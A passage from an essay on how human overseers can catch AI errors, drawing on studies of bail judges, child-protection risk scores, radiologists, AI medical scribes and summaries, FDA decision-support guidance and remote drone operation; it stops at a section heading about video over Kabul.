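Both groups of judges used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way, so the difference between them probably came from their private information. To check this, the researchers used a model to predict the judges' decisions from the shared facts alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, which suggests that their private information was useful, while the worse judges did worse than theirs, apparently because their private information only added noise. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the worse judges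 put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

The evidence about what the judges relied on is only suggestive. Still, anyone who can check overseers' records individually should, because the average would justify taking discretion away from every judge in the city, including those who improve on the algorithm.

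*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which families to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. For a randomly chosen group of households, the team could see a risk score based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection. The score did not take the new allegation into account. The workers knew this, and they read out the full account of the call before anyone looked at the score.

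Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (p = 0.068), and a combined index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). These results are encouraging, but both p-values are close to the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. An earlier draft by Grimon and Mills put the fall in injury admissions at 29%.

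With the score, the teams chose different families to investigate, but they did not investigate more families overall or more of those with high scores. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the teams had the score, compared with about 6% when they did not. Workers with the score also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes slightly more often in their notes, so the score may have freed them to think about what it left out.

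Legal constraints ruled out a trial group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Teams that had the score did slightly better than this estimate, even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, but the difference could be due to chance.

They think it helped that the workers had a source of evidence that the model lacked, and suggest that restricting a model's inputs may be useful if the model stays accurate. Copying this without testing it first would be risky, because a model that could use the allegation might do better than the team.

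A second trial found a similar benefit, but in this one the supervisors' decisions moved towards the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who could see a score ordered more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

The judges' results and the two trials conflict less than they seem to, because an AI can help its overseer even if the overseer makes the AI's decisions worse. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges don't improve on an algorithm. The trials tested whether an algorithm improves on unaided workers, and it appears to.

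### The average experiment

The largest review of such experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), shows the same pattern. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

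People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people who were 81% accurate at classifying birds reached 90% with the help of an AI that was 73% accurate. For fake hotel reviews, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were only 55% accurate, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

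This is the strongest general evidence against assuming that a human in the loop improves the result. AI has become much better since 2023, so a person would probably make the result worse on more tasks now.

However, the review does not separate overseers who had evidence the AI lacked from those who did not. Vaccaro and colleagues recorded 11 features of each experiment, including the type of task, the type of participant and whether the AI explained its answer, but they did not record this one. It may matter a great deal, because Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that contextual information improved radiologists' performance, while AI predictions did not on average. The review also can't settle cases where a rare error does extreme harm, because many of the experiments measured only overall accuracy. Vaccaro and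 colleagues say that a less accurate person may be worth including if that person prevents such errors.

Another objection is that the participants had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers behind the review and found that only 10 had told participants the right answer after each case. A typical experiment had 30 cases and no practice. When the AI explained itself and participants also got feedback, the human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two working alone (*g* = 0.30, though the uncertainty includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.31). None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so something else may explain the difference. But many workplaces could easily tell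 overseers how their past decisions turned out.

### Choosing a procedure

There are at least four ways to combine the overseer's observation with the AI's report. Each has a drawback, and an owner can use more than one.

| Procedure | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer judges first, then sees the AI's report | Time on every case, and delay in urgent ones | Overseers abandon correct first judgements, or enter the same one every time |
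| The overseer learns what information the AI had | Somebody must keep the description accurate for each case | Overseers override as often without an extra fact as with one |
| The overseer states an observation for each override | Some correct overrides are hard to put into words, and people may not bother | Reasons turn into stock phrases, or overrides stop while inserted errors get through |
| A rule combines the two judgements | The owner needs past cases with known outcomes, and the overseer loses the final say | The rule keeps outvoting observations that prove right |

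Judging first keeps the AI's report from influencing what the overseer looks for, but the report can still change the overseer's judgement afterwards. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to estimate from photographs the probability that somebody was over 21. Participants gave a first estimate, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their estimate. Across 60,252 pairs of estimates, people revised most when the AI contradicted a first estimate that was nearly certain.

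This is worrying for oversight, because an overseer who has just seen an open door is close to certain, and an AI without a door sensor may well contradict them. But the experiment may exaggerate the danger. The participants had no private information, only their impression of a face, so they could reasonably take the AI's disagreement as a sign that they had misjudged it. An owner could guard against the problem by requiring a new observation before anyone reverses a first judgement, so the supervisor in the cold store would have to go back to the door.

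**Telling the overseer what information the AI had** should help them avoid both double counting and constant weights. Call screeners have told researchers that they were unsure what information their model used. But a general reminder may not be enough. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2023), Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues had 664 people predict house prices with the help of a model that lacked some relevant facts about each house. Participants practised on 12 houses with feedback, then did 12 more without feedback.

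Participants who saw prompts about the missing facts as they worked were more likely to combine the model's prediction with their own judgement, but their predictions were not reliably more accurate. People with less experience of house prices did worse if they learned during practice that the model lacked information and then got no further reminders. Prompts that named the specific missing facts each time reduced this harm. It seems people who know only that the AI is missing something may adjust its answers without knowing which way. Telling the supervisor "the AI has no reading from the door" is more useful than saying "the AI may lack some information".

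**Requiring an observation for each override** follows Grove and Meehl's suggestion that people should overrule a formula only on clear-cut facts. An overseer could cite "saw the door open at 02:10" but not "didn't feel right". The owner can later check the recorded observations to see which kinds turned out to be right. For bail judges, such a record might have shown that financial resources were a better reason to override than an out-of-state address, to which the worse judges gave too much weight.

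The danger is that agreeing becomes the easy option. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that a recommendation of leniency made bail judges 30–40% more likely to be lenient in marginal cases. She thinks recommendations may change what judges risk by making certain decisions. Presumably a judge who follows one has something to point to if the case goes badly. More scrutiny doesn't necessarily help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. To keep the burden even, the owner can ask for a stated observation on a random sample of approvals as well.

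**Combining by rule** keeps the overseer from giving way to the AI, because the overseer's judgement goes into the calculation unchanged. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups of people and AI models were more accurate than people or models alone, because the people and the models made different mistakes. Shi and colleagues' rules did not produce this gain, so an owner should test a rule on past cases before relying on it.

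A simpler rule sends only some cases to people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a study of fact-checking, found that the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident, and otherwise to give a person the case along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the AI's predictions added a negligible benefit beyond this division of work. The rule has a serious weakness when the overseer has information the AI lacks. The cold store's AI has no evidence that the door is open, so it may be very confident on the night when the supervisor needs to step in. A rule that relies on the AI's confidence should therefore also let overseers raise cases they have observed themselves.

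A rule can also prevent double counting if it counts each source once. For the jammed door, the wall probe would multiply the odds that the door is open by six, however many displays and AI reports relied on it. A second thermometer would add little, since it would mostly confirm that the air was warming, which failing machinery could also cause. A draught in the corridor is better evidence about the door. If a draught is also six times as likely with the door open, and is unrelated to the probe's errors or the machinery, the rule would correctly put the probability that the door is open at 90%. If the supervisor can see that the door is open, the rule should treat that observation as decisive.

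## Clinical decision support: patient, image and record

It is harder to avoid counting the same evidence twice in a hospital than in a cold store, because a clinician's access to evidence changes from task to task. A doctor may examine one patient while the AI has only the record, read another patient's X-ray alongside an AI that sees the same image, and rely on an AI summary of a third patient's file. A doctor can check an AI's note of a visit they attended against their own memory, but they have nothing to check a summary against if they have never opened the record.

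| What the clinician does | AI errors they could notice | Evidence that would reveal them | Errors they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines the patient, while the AI uses the record | Advice based on a record that is wrong or incomplete | The patient's appearance and answers, or a repeated measurement | A disease with no signs yet |
| Reads the same scan as the AI | A shadow the AI overlooked or misread | Their own reading, and the patient's history if the AI lacks it | A tumour that the scan does not show |
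| Checks an AI note of a visit they attended | An invented examination, a wrong drug, a missing complaint | Their memory of the visit | Anything they have forgotten or misheard |
| Reads an AI summary of a record they have not opened | A contradiction or a medically implausible statement | General medical knowledge | Most omissions, and any plausible mistake |

### At the bedside

Someone who can see, touch and question a patient may discover that the patient stopped taking a drug on their medication list months ago, or that a low blood pressure reading came from a badly fitted cuff. The physicians in the bleeding study may have learned about patients' blood thinners by asking them.

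Nurses also sometimes worry about a patient before they can say exactly why. They may then take the patient's blood pressure more often than scheduled, or add a comment to a reading. An early-warning system called CONCERN uses such patterns in nurses' records to predict which patients will deteriorate. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2025) reports a year-long test in 74 hospital units, where staff in half of them could see its score. Across 60,893 hospital stays, patients in the units with the score had a 35.6% lower risk of death and 11.2% shorter stays. Unexpected transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%, perhaps because staff acted sooner.

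This is good evidence that nurses' concern is worth acting on. It doesn't show how much of that concern comes from things vital signs don't capture, because a nurse may also check a patient more often after seeing a worrying reading. Once a hospital uses CONCERN, a nurse and the software are no longer separate sources. If the software flags a patient the nurse is already worried about, the flag may only reflect the nurse's worry. If nurses began to make fewer extra checks on patients with low scores, the software would lose the evidence it needs.

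However, there is strong evidence that AI reasons about cases better than most doctors. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, the AI reached the right diagnosis in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. Because both had to ask for information, the AI was probably better at both choosing what to find out and interpreting it.

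But a simulated patient has no body to examine. Someone had to notice or invent every finding and put it into words. A dialysis catheter below the collarbone would be a line of text that the AI could get by asking, whereas Hart, the nurse in Nevada, saw his patient's catheter without asking. Simulated patients also don't usually look frightened, smell of alcohol or contradict what they said an hour ago. The study therefore compares judgement when both sides have the same access, and the AI clearly did better. It doesn't show how often a doctor at the bedside would find a fact that the AI had no way to request.

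The obvious response for a hospital is to let the clinician gather observations and the AI reason about them. This could work very well, but the AI would depend on what the clinician noticed and typed in. If a doctor mistook a dialysis catheter for an ordinary drip, the AI's agreement with the doctor's plan would be a shared-source error, because both would be relying on the same mistaken observation.

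### Radiologists and an AI with the same X-ray

When a clinician and an AI read the same image, the clinician can still catch the AI's misreadings, and may also know something about the patient that the image doesn't show. Agarwal and colleagues measured the value of that extra knowledge separately from the value of the AI. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. The radiologists knew this and saw 50 examples of its output before they began.

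Each radiologist worked under four conditions:

- the X-ray alone;
- the X-ray and the AI's probability for each possible finding;
- the X-ray and the clinical history, meaning the treating doctor's notes, the vital signs and the laboratory results;
- the X-ray with both the AI's probabilities and the history.

Most of the radiologists (159) read a different set of 15 patient cases under each condition. Another 33, from a hospital group in Vietnam, read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget their earlier answers. The remaining 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it.

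Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the averaged opinion of five chest specialists. Their main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and middle of the chest.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but on average they came no closer to the specialists' opinion. Seeing the clinical history brought them 4.0% closer to that opinion. The researchers found no sign that having one kind of information changed the effect of the other.

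One of their examples shows why the patient's history helps. A cloudy area on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pneumonia is likely, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. Even a skilled reader can't tell from the image whether the patient has been coughing.

The 4.0% figure calls for some caution because the specialists who set the standard also read the history. A misleading note from a treating doctor could have led both the radiologists and the specialists to the same error, and the study would have counted their agreement as an improvement.

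### Why the AI's predictions did not help

The AI's average effect was close to zero because its benefits and harms cancelled out. Confident predictions that a finding was absent helped radiologists, while uncertain predictions did harm. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but did harm when radiologists had been confident that a finding was absent.

A perfect reasoner would not lose accuracy on average from extra information, so the radiologists must have been misusing it. Agarwal and colleagues described how they updated their beliefs with this equation:

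log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading).

A perfect reasoner has *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and counts only the AI evidence that their own reading did not already contain. In the version that fitted the radiologists best, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, and they treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own reading.

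The radiologists made two mistakes, which the researchers call automation neglect and signal dependence neglect. Automation neglect means giving the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. Alone, this would waste information without making anyone worse off, because radiologists would still adjust their assessments in the right direction, only not far enough. Signal dependence neglect means ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, which can lead radiologists to adjust their assessments in the wrong direction.

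Suppose that 10% of patients have a cloudy lung, that a radiologist who sees a hazy patch puts the chance at 50%, and that the AI's estimate is 30%. If the AI usually gives 60% for patches that radiologists find this suspicious, its 30% is a reason for the radiologist to lower the estimate, since both are judging the same patch. The equation with *b* = 0.26 instead raises the radiologist's estimate to 59%, because it treats 30% as evidence of disease whenever the frequency among patients is only 10%.

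The researchers estimated that treating the AI as a separate source would shift radiologists' probabilities in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, the AI's help moved the probabilities 4.2 percentage points further from the specialists' answer. In another 25.1%, the shift would be in the right direction without overshooting, and the AI's help moved the probabilities 9.5 points closer. In the remaining half, the shift would be in the right direction but could overshoot, and the probabilities ended up 3.2 points further away.

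Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's predicted probability of airspace opacity to calculate whether each X-ray should be read by the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. When a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should read almost all X-rays alone. When it costs a great deal, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would be best to show them the prediction far more often. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported that Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol later argued in an editorial for a clear separation of roles between AI and radiologists.

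If a hospital divides the work this way, nobody reads the history in the cases that go to the AI alone, so nobody learns about the cough. CheXpert also dates from 2019, so the hospital should repeat the comparison with the system it intends to buy.

### Later work on the same question

Two analyses of the experiment's public data, both from November 2026, add detail. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) examines which radiologists gained from the AI. Average accuracy across 15 findings was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more, and so did those whose confidence matched their accuracy. A radiologist whose confidence was better matched by one standard deviation gained about half a percentage point more than an equally accurate colleague. That link was weaker and no longer statistically significant when Martin looked only at readings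 with the clinical history, so it is a poor basis for deciding which radiologists should see the AI.

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, trained a model to choose for each X-ray between the AI, a radiologist, and a radiologist assisted by the AI. They scored each answer by how close its probability came to the specialists' verdict, with 1 as a perfect score. If radiologists' time cost nothing, choosing case by case scored 0.795 for airspace opacity, compared with 0.771 for always using an assisted radiologist and 0.697 for the AI alone. For abnormalities of the heart and middle chest, choosing case by case and the AI alone both scored 0.768, and assisted radiologists scored 0.743. The test covered only 65 X-rays, and this kind of score favours probabilities near 0 or 1 over more cautious ones. Still, the results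 suggest that a hospital should measure what its radiologists add separately for each finding, because consulting them may be worthwhile for only some findings.

Exactly how people go wrong is less certain. When Kovach and colleagues fitted the same kind of updating model to their experiment on guessing ages, two rival models predicted people's answers better. Their participants saw only a recommendation such as "More likely Over 21", while the radiologists saw a probability, so radiologists may update differently. The finding that the AI brought no average gain doesn't depend on the updating model.

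*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. In the first year with the AI, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, and by the second year, 12%. Either they had learned that the AI was usually right or they had begun to defer to it, and the agreement rate cannot distinguish the two. Reassuringly, patients' death rates stayed roughly the same while the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, but a small rise in missed clots could easily go unnoticed in death rates.

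Follow-up scans didn't establish whether the radiologists or the AI had been right. Some radiologists had diagnosed a clot where the AI detected none, and some of those patients had another scan within 30 days. In 54% of these later scans, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

### When researchers make the AI wrong on purpose

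Planting errors avoids this problem because the researchers know which advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations.

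Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Because some physicians did not consult it, and half of the second group's cases came with error-free recommendations, reading a wrong recommendation probably lowered performance by more than these differences.

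The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether these physicians would have done better without ChatGPT. They also had no patient to go back to. The trial suggests that a course on the weaknesses of AI is not enough protection when clinicians have only the same written case as the AI.

Readers who can examine an image themselves may still follow a wrong suggestion that they believe came from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of such suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

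Other studies found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people read X-rays on their own before seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations. It contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on the AI and mostly trusted their own judgment. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the results are consistent with people resisting bad advice better when they are expert in the task and have already formed their own view.

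### Notes of a visit and summaries of a record

Many doctors now use an AI scribe to draft notes from their consultations. A doctor who was in the room has independent access to what happened and can use it to check the draft. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch-speaking cardiologists describe a scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or plant care, an absurd mistake that is easy to spot. They also caught "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft, after a heart patient had talked about having had cancer. This mistake is more dangerous because it reads like normal medical advice. The cardiologists could reject it because they knew they had never said it.

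*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports on a pilot at UC Davis in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. The physicians checked for omissions, invented content, material that did not belong in the note, and bias. They found accidental omissions in 18% of the rated notes and invented content in 11.5%. The true share of omissions may be higher, because the physicians could report only what they remembered. In another trial, reported in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen invented content, including drug allergies and medications that nobody had discussed.

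A scribe also misses whatever people do not say aloud. In an interview with the medical publication Federal Practitioner, the AI researcher Maxim Topaz mentions nonverbal cues and examination findings that the clinician notices but does not narrate. If a doctor sees that a patient's skin is slightly yellow and says nothing, only the doctor can add it to the note. It is safest to do this straight after the visit, before the doctor can confuse the details with the next patient's. If the doctor signs the draft without adding it, a colleague who later relies on the record will have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

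That colleague may see even less if an AI summarises the record. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 comments from ten physicians on AI summaries of patients' charts. Most of the feedback was positive. When the physicians found problems, missing or confusing information was more common than invented information. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as "severe" when the record said "moderate". A reader who had not opened the record would find nothing odd in that sentence, and might refer the patient for a valve operation.

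The figures for hospital discharge summaries are similar. According to TechTarget, physicians who gave feedback on 100 AI-written summaries reported omissions in 25% and invented information in 2%. They rated about 88% of the unedited summaries as having no potential for harm. These physicians presumably knew the patients, so they could notice omissions more easily than a family doctor who receives the summary a week later.

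Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) describes a test using simulated discharge summaries with planted errors, such as a wrong chemotherapy regimen or an inconsistent laboratory value. Oncology specialists found 47.8% of the errors on average, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8%. On this evidence, a hospital should let an AI proofread its summaries. However, proofreading only catches errors that conflict with something else the proofreader can read. A person or AI checking for omissions also needs the full record, and even then can't find facts that were never recorded.

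There are good reasons not to have clinicians write all the summaries themselves. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, GPT-4 was less likely than practising clinicians to omit important information from simulated primary-care records. Overall, the clinicians' summaries scored only slightly higher, 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00. Clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read a record before summarising it, and a standard appointment in British general practice lasts ten minutes. Without the AI, many doctors would have read only part of the record before seeing the patient.

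A better aim is to make a few facts easy to check. The system in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* attaches references to its statements, and clinicians liked being able to verify them. A reference would let a doctor open the heart scan and see the word "moderate". But references don't help a doctor find omissions, because a missing statement has no reference. To help with omissions, the hospital could display the allergy list, current medications and latest kidney results next to the summary, straight from the record. A doctor could then see, independently of the AI, whatever the record contains about the facts most likely to make a treatment dangerous, and would have to trust the summary only for the rest.

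### What the FDA means by independent review

American law uses similar language for a different purpose. Since 2016, it has excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate that software as one. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software is excluded. The current version, issued on 29 January, replaced one from 6 January.

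Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* says that, to be exempt from regulation as a device, software must, among other conditions, be intended to let a clinician "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that the clinician should not have to rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient. The law firm Frier Levitt explains that, to meet this condition, the software or its label should, on the FDA's recommendation, state the intended use, the intended patients and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. According to the National Law Review, developers of software that interprets images or signals should expect it to be regulated as a device even if it meets this condition, so an AI that reads X-rays would normally not qualify for the exemption.

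The 2026 guidance also changes how the FDA treats urgent decisions. The 2022 version dealt with them under a separate condition, about whether the software merely supports the clinician's judgement. The FDA now holds that a clinician may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation independently when a decision is time-critical, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Little has changed in practice, because such software is still regulated. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the guidance's example of software that predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, which remains a device. The FDA has not said exactly when a decision becomes time-critical.

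The guidance determines which products fall under device regulation. It doesn't address whether a hospital's clinicians can catch the AI's errors, and a product could satisfy the condition while giving clinicians no evidence of their own about the patient.

Suppose software recommends urgent treatment for a dangerously high potassium level and displays the laboratory result, the guideline threshold and the reasoning that connects them. The clinician reviews these and finds them sound. But red blood cells sometimes burst in the sample tube and release potassium, so the result can be high when the patient's own level is normal. If the laboratory has not noticed, the software's reasons will not reveal the mistake. A fresh blood sample could, and a tracing of the heart's rhythm might give an earlier clue, because very high potassium often disturbs that rhythm.

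Reviewing the reasons is still useful because it can reveal that the software applied an adult threshold to a child, which another blood test would not reveal. A list of inputs can also show the clinician what information the software lacked, and therefore what to look for. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check.

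In an emergency, looking at the patient can be quicker than reviewing an algorithm. Hart had no time to study how the sepsis alert worked, but he could see the catheter. A hospital that uses time-critical software could decide in advance which bedside check should come before each recommended treatment. Before giving a large dose of fluid, staff could look for a dialysis catheter and ask the patient or a relative about kidney disease. These checks take a few seconds and don't depend on the software.

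## Remote drone operation: what reaches the operator over the link

A nurse who doubts a screen can walk to the bed and check the patient, but a drone operator may be many kilometres from what the screen shows. Everything the operator learns comes through a camera and a radio link, and software may process it on the way.

A hypothetical delivery drone is about to lower a parcel into a garden. Its AI has concluded that the lawn is clear, but a small child has just walked onto it. Whether the operator can see the child depends on the view sent over the link.

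| What the operator has | AI errors the operator could notice | Errors the operator would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided sight of the drone and the garden | The drone is over the wrong garden, or the child is on the lawn | Anything behind a hedge or too far away to make out |
| Raw video | The child, if in the picture and large enough to recognise | A child just outside the picture, or one who arrives during the delay |
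| Video with AI labels | A child with no label, or a garden gnome labelled "child" | The same as with raw video, and mistakes about objects too blurred to recognise without the label |
| A list of detections that the AI has ranked | False alarms on the list | Anything the AI left off the list or placed too low |
| No view, because the link has failed | None | All of them, until somebody sees the result |

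### Seeing the aircraft itself

American rules for small civil drones begin with the view in the first row. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Visual line of sight aircraft operation*, section 107.31 of the aviation rules, requires the pilot, anyone else at the controls and any visual observer to be able to see the aircraft throughout the flight with no aid except glasses or contact lenses. This is so that the crew can know where the drone is, tell its tilt, height and direction, watch for other aircraft and hazards, and make sure that it endangers nobody's life or property. According to Rotate Pilot's *14 CFR 107.31*, a study guide for pilots, either the pilot or the observer must keep watch, and binoculars do not satisfy the rule.

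The pilot's direct view of the drone does not depend on its software. If the GPS receiver drifts, the map may show the drone over a field while the pilot can see it above a road. The pilot can also notice a helicopter coming from the side, which a camera pointing down at the garden would not show.

At 400 metres, a drone 35 centimetres wide is only about three times as wide as the finest detail that normal eyesight can resolve. The pilot might see a dot but be unable to tell which way the drone is facing. That wouldn't satisfy section 107.31, which requires the pilot to be able to tell the drone's direction and tilt.

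If the radio link fails while the drone is in sight, the pilot can still watch it and shout a warning to people underneath, but cannot steer it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the pilot keeps epistemic access but loses most causal power.

### Flying beyond sight

A pilot who must always see the drone cannot use it to inspect 100 kilometres of pipeline or carry medicine to a distant village. Under the current small-drone rules, operators who want to fly a drone out of sight need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They replace eyesight with other sources of information, such as the drone's reports of its own position, its cameras, radio broadcasts from other aircraft, and sometimes ground radar.

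Each of these replaces only part of what eyesight provides, and some are less independent than they seem. The position on the operator's map usually comes from the same GPS receiver that steers the drone, so the map can be wrong in the same way as the charts on the Royal Majesty. A ground radar could reveal the error. Many crewed aircraft broadcast their position using equipment called ADS-B Out. These broadcasts don't depend on the drone's AI, but aircraft without the equipment don't appear.

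In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules meant to make long-distance drone flights routine. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version was still not out on 3 December 2026. A White House office had been reviewing it since 10 July, and the legal deadline was 7 December.

The most contested part of the proposal is who gives way. Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would in some circumstances have to yield to drones, except when arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, and over the most densely populated areas. But a pilot can only yield to a drone they know about. Suppose a light aircraft flying at 50 metres a second is a kilometre from a two-metre-wide drone coming towards it at 20. The drone is a speck, and the two will meet in about 14 seconds.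 Ryan reports that in January the FAA reopened public comments on right of way and on broadcasting equipment, and that the Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the agency's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would communicate and avoid collisions.

There is still a good case for allowing such flights. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects routine long-distance flights to help emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics if the safety architecture is right. Human eyesight is also limited. A ground radar that tracks everything above a valley would watch for other aircraft, the rule's third purpose, better than a person could.

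### What a raw video feed leaves out

Suppose the delivery drone sends its operator video that no AI has processed. The operator can then see the camera's view independently of any AI, but the camera and the link still limit what that view shows.

The camera covers only part of the scene. From 30 metres up, a lens with a 60-degree view takes in a strip of ground about 35 metres wide. If the operator zooms in to a 10-degree view to inspect the lawn, the strip shrinks to about 5 metres, and a child standing 4 metres from its centre disappears from the screen.

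The video also arrives late. If it takes half a second to reach the operator, the operator takes a second to react, and the stop command takes a tenth of a second to reach the drone, a child running at 3 metres a second covers nearly 5 metres in that time. The lawn could look empty when the operator approves the drop, and a child could be in the middle of it before a stop command takes effect.

To fit video through a weak link, compression software discards fine detail and mostly sends the changes between one picture and the next. If the picture of the 35-metre strip is 1,920 pixels wide, a toddler whose shoulders are 30 centimetres wide spans about 17 pixels. If the link can carry only 480 pixels across, the toddler spans about four, and a child in a green coat may merge with the grass. When data goes missing, some video players keep showing the last good picture, so the operator may mistake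 a frozen image of an empty lawn for a live one unless it carries a running clock.

These limits exist even when the AI makes no mistake, so an operator who is shown the video in full may still be unable to check the AI's conclusion.

If the AI steers the camera, the video has the same weakness as the six door pictures the AI chose in the cold store. An AI that has not detected the child has no reason to turn the camera towards the child. The operator needs to be able to take over the camera or have a second one with a fixed wide view.

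### Eight hours of video over Kabul

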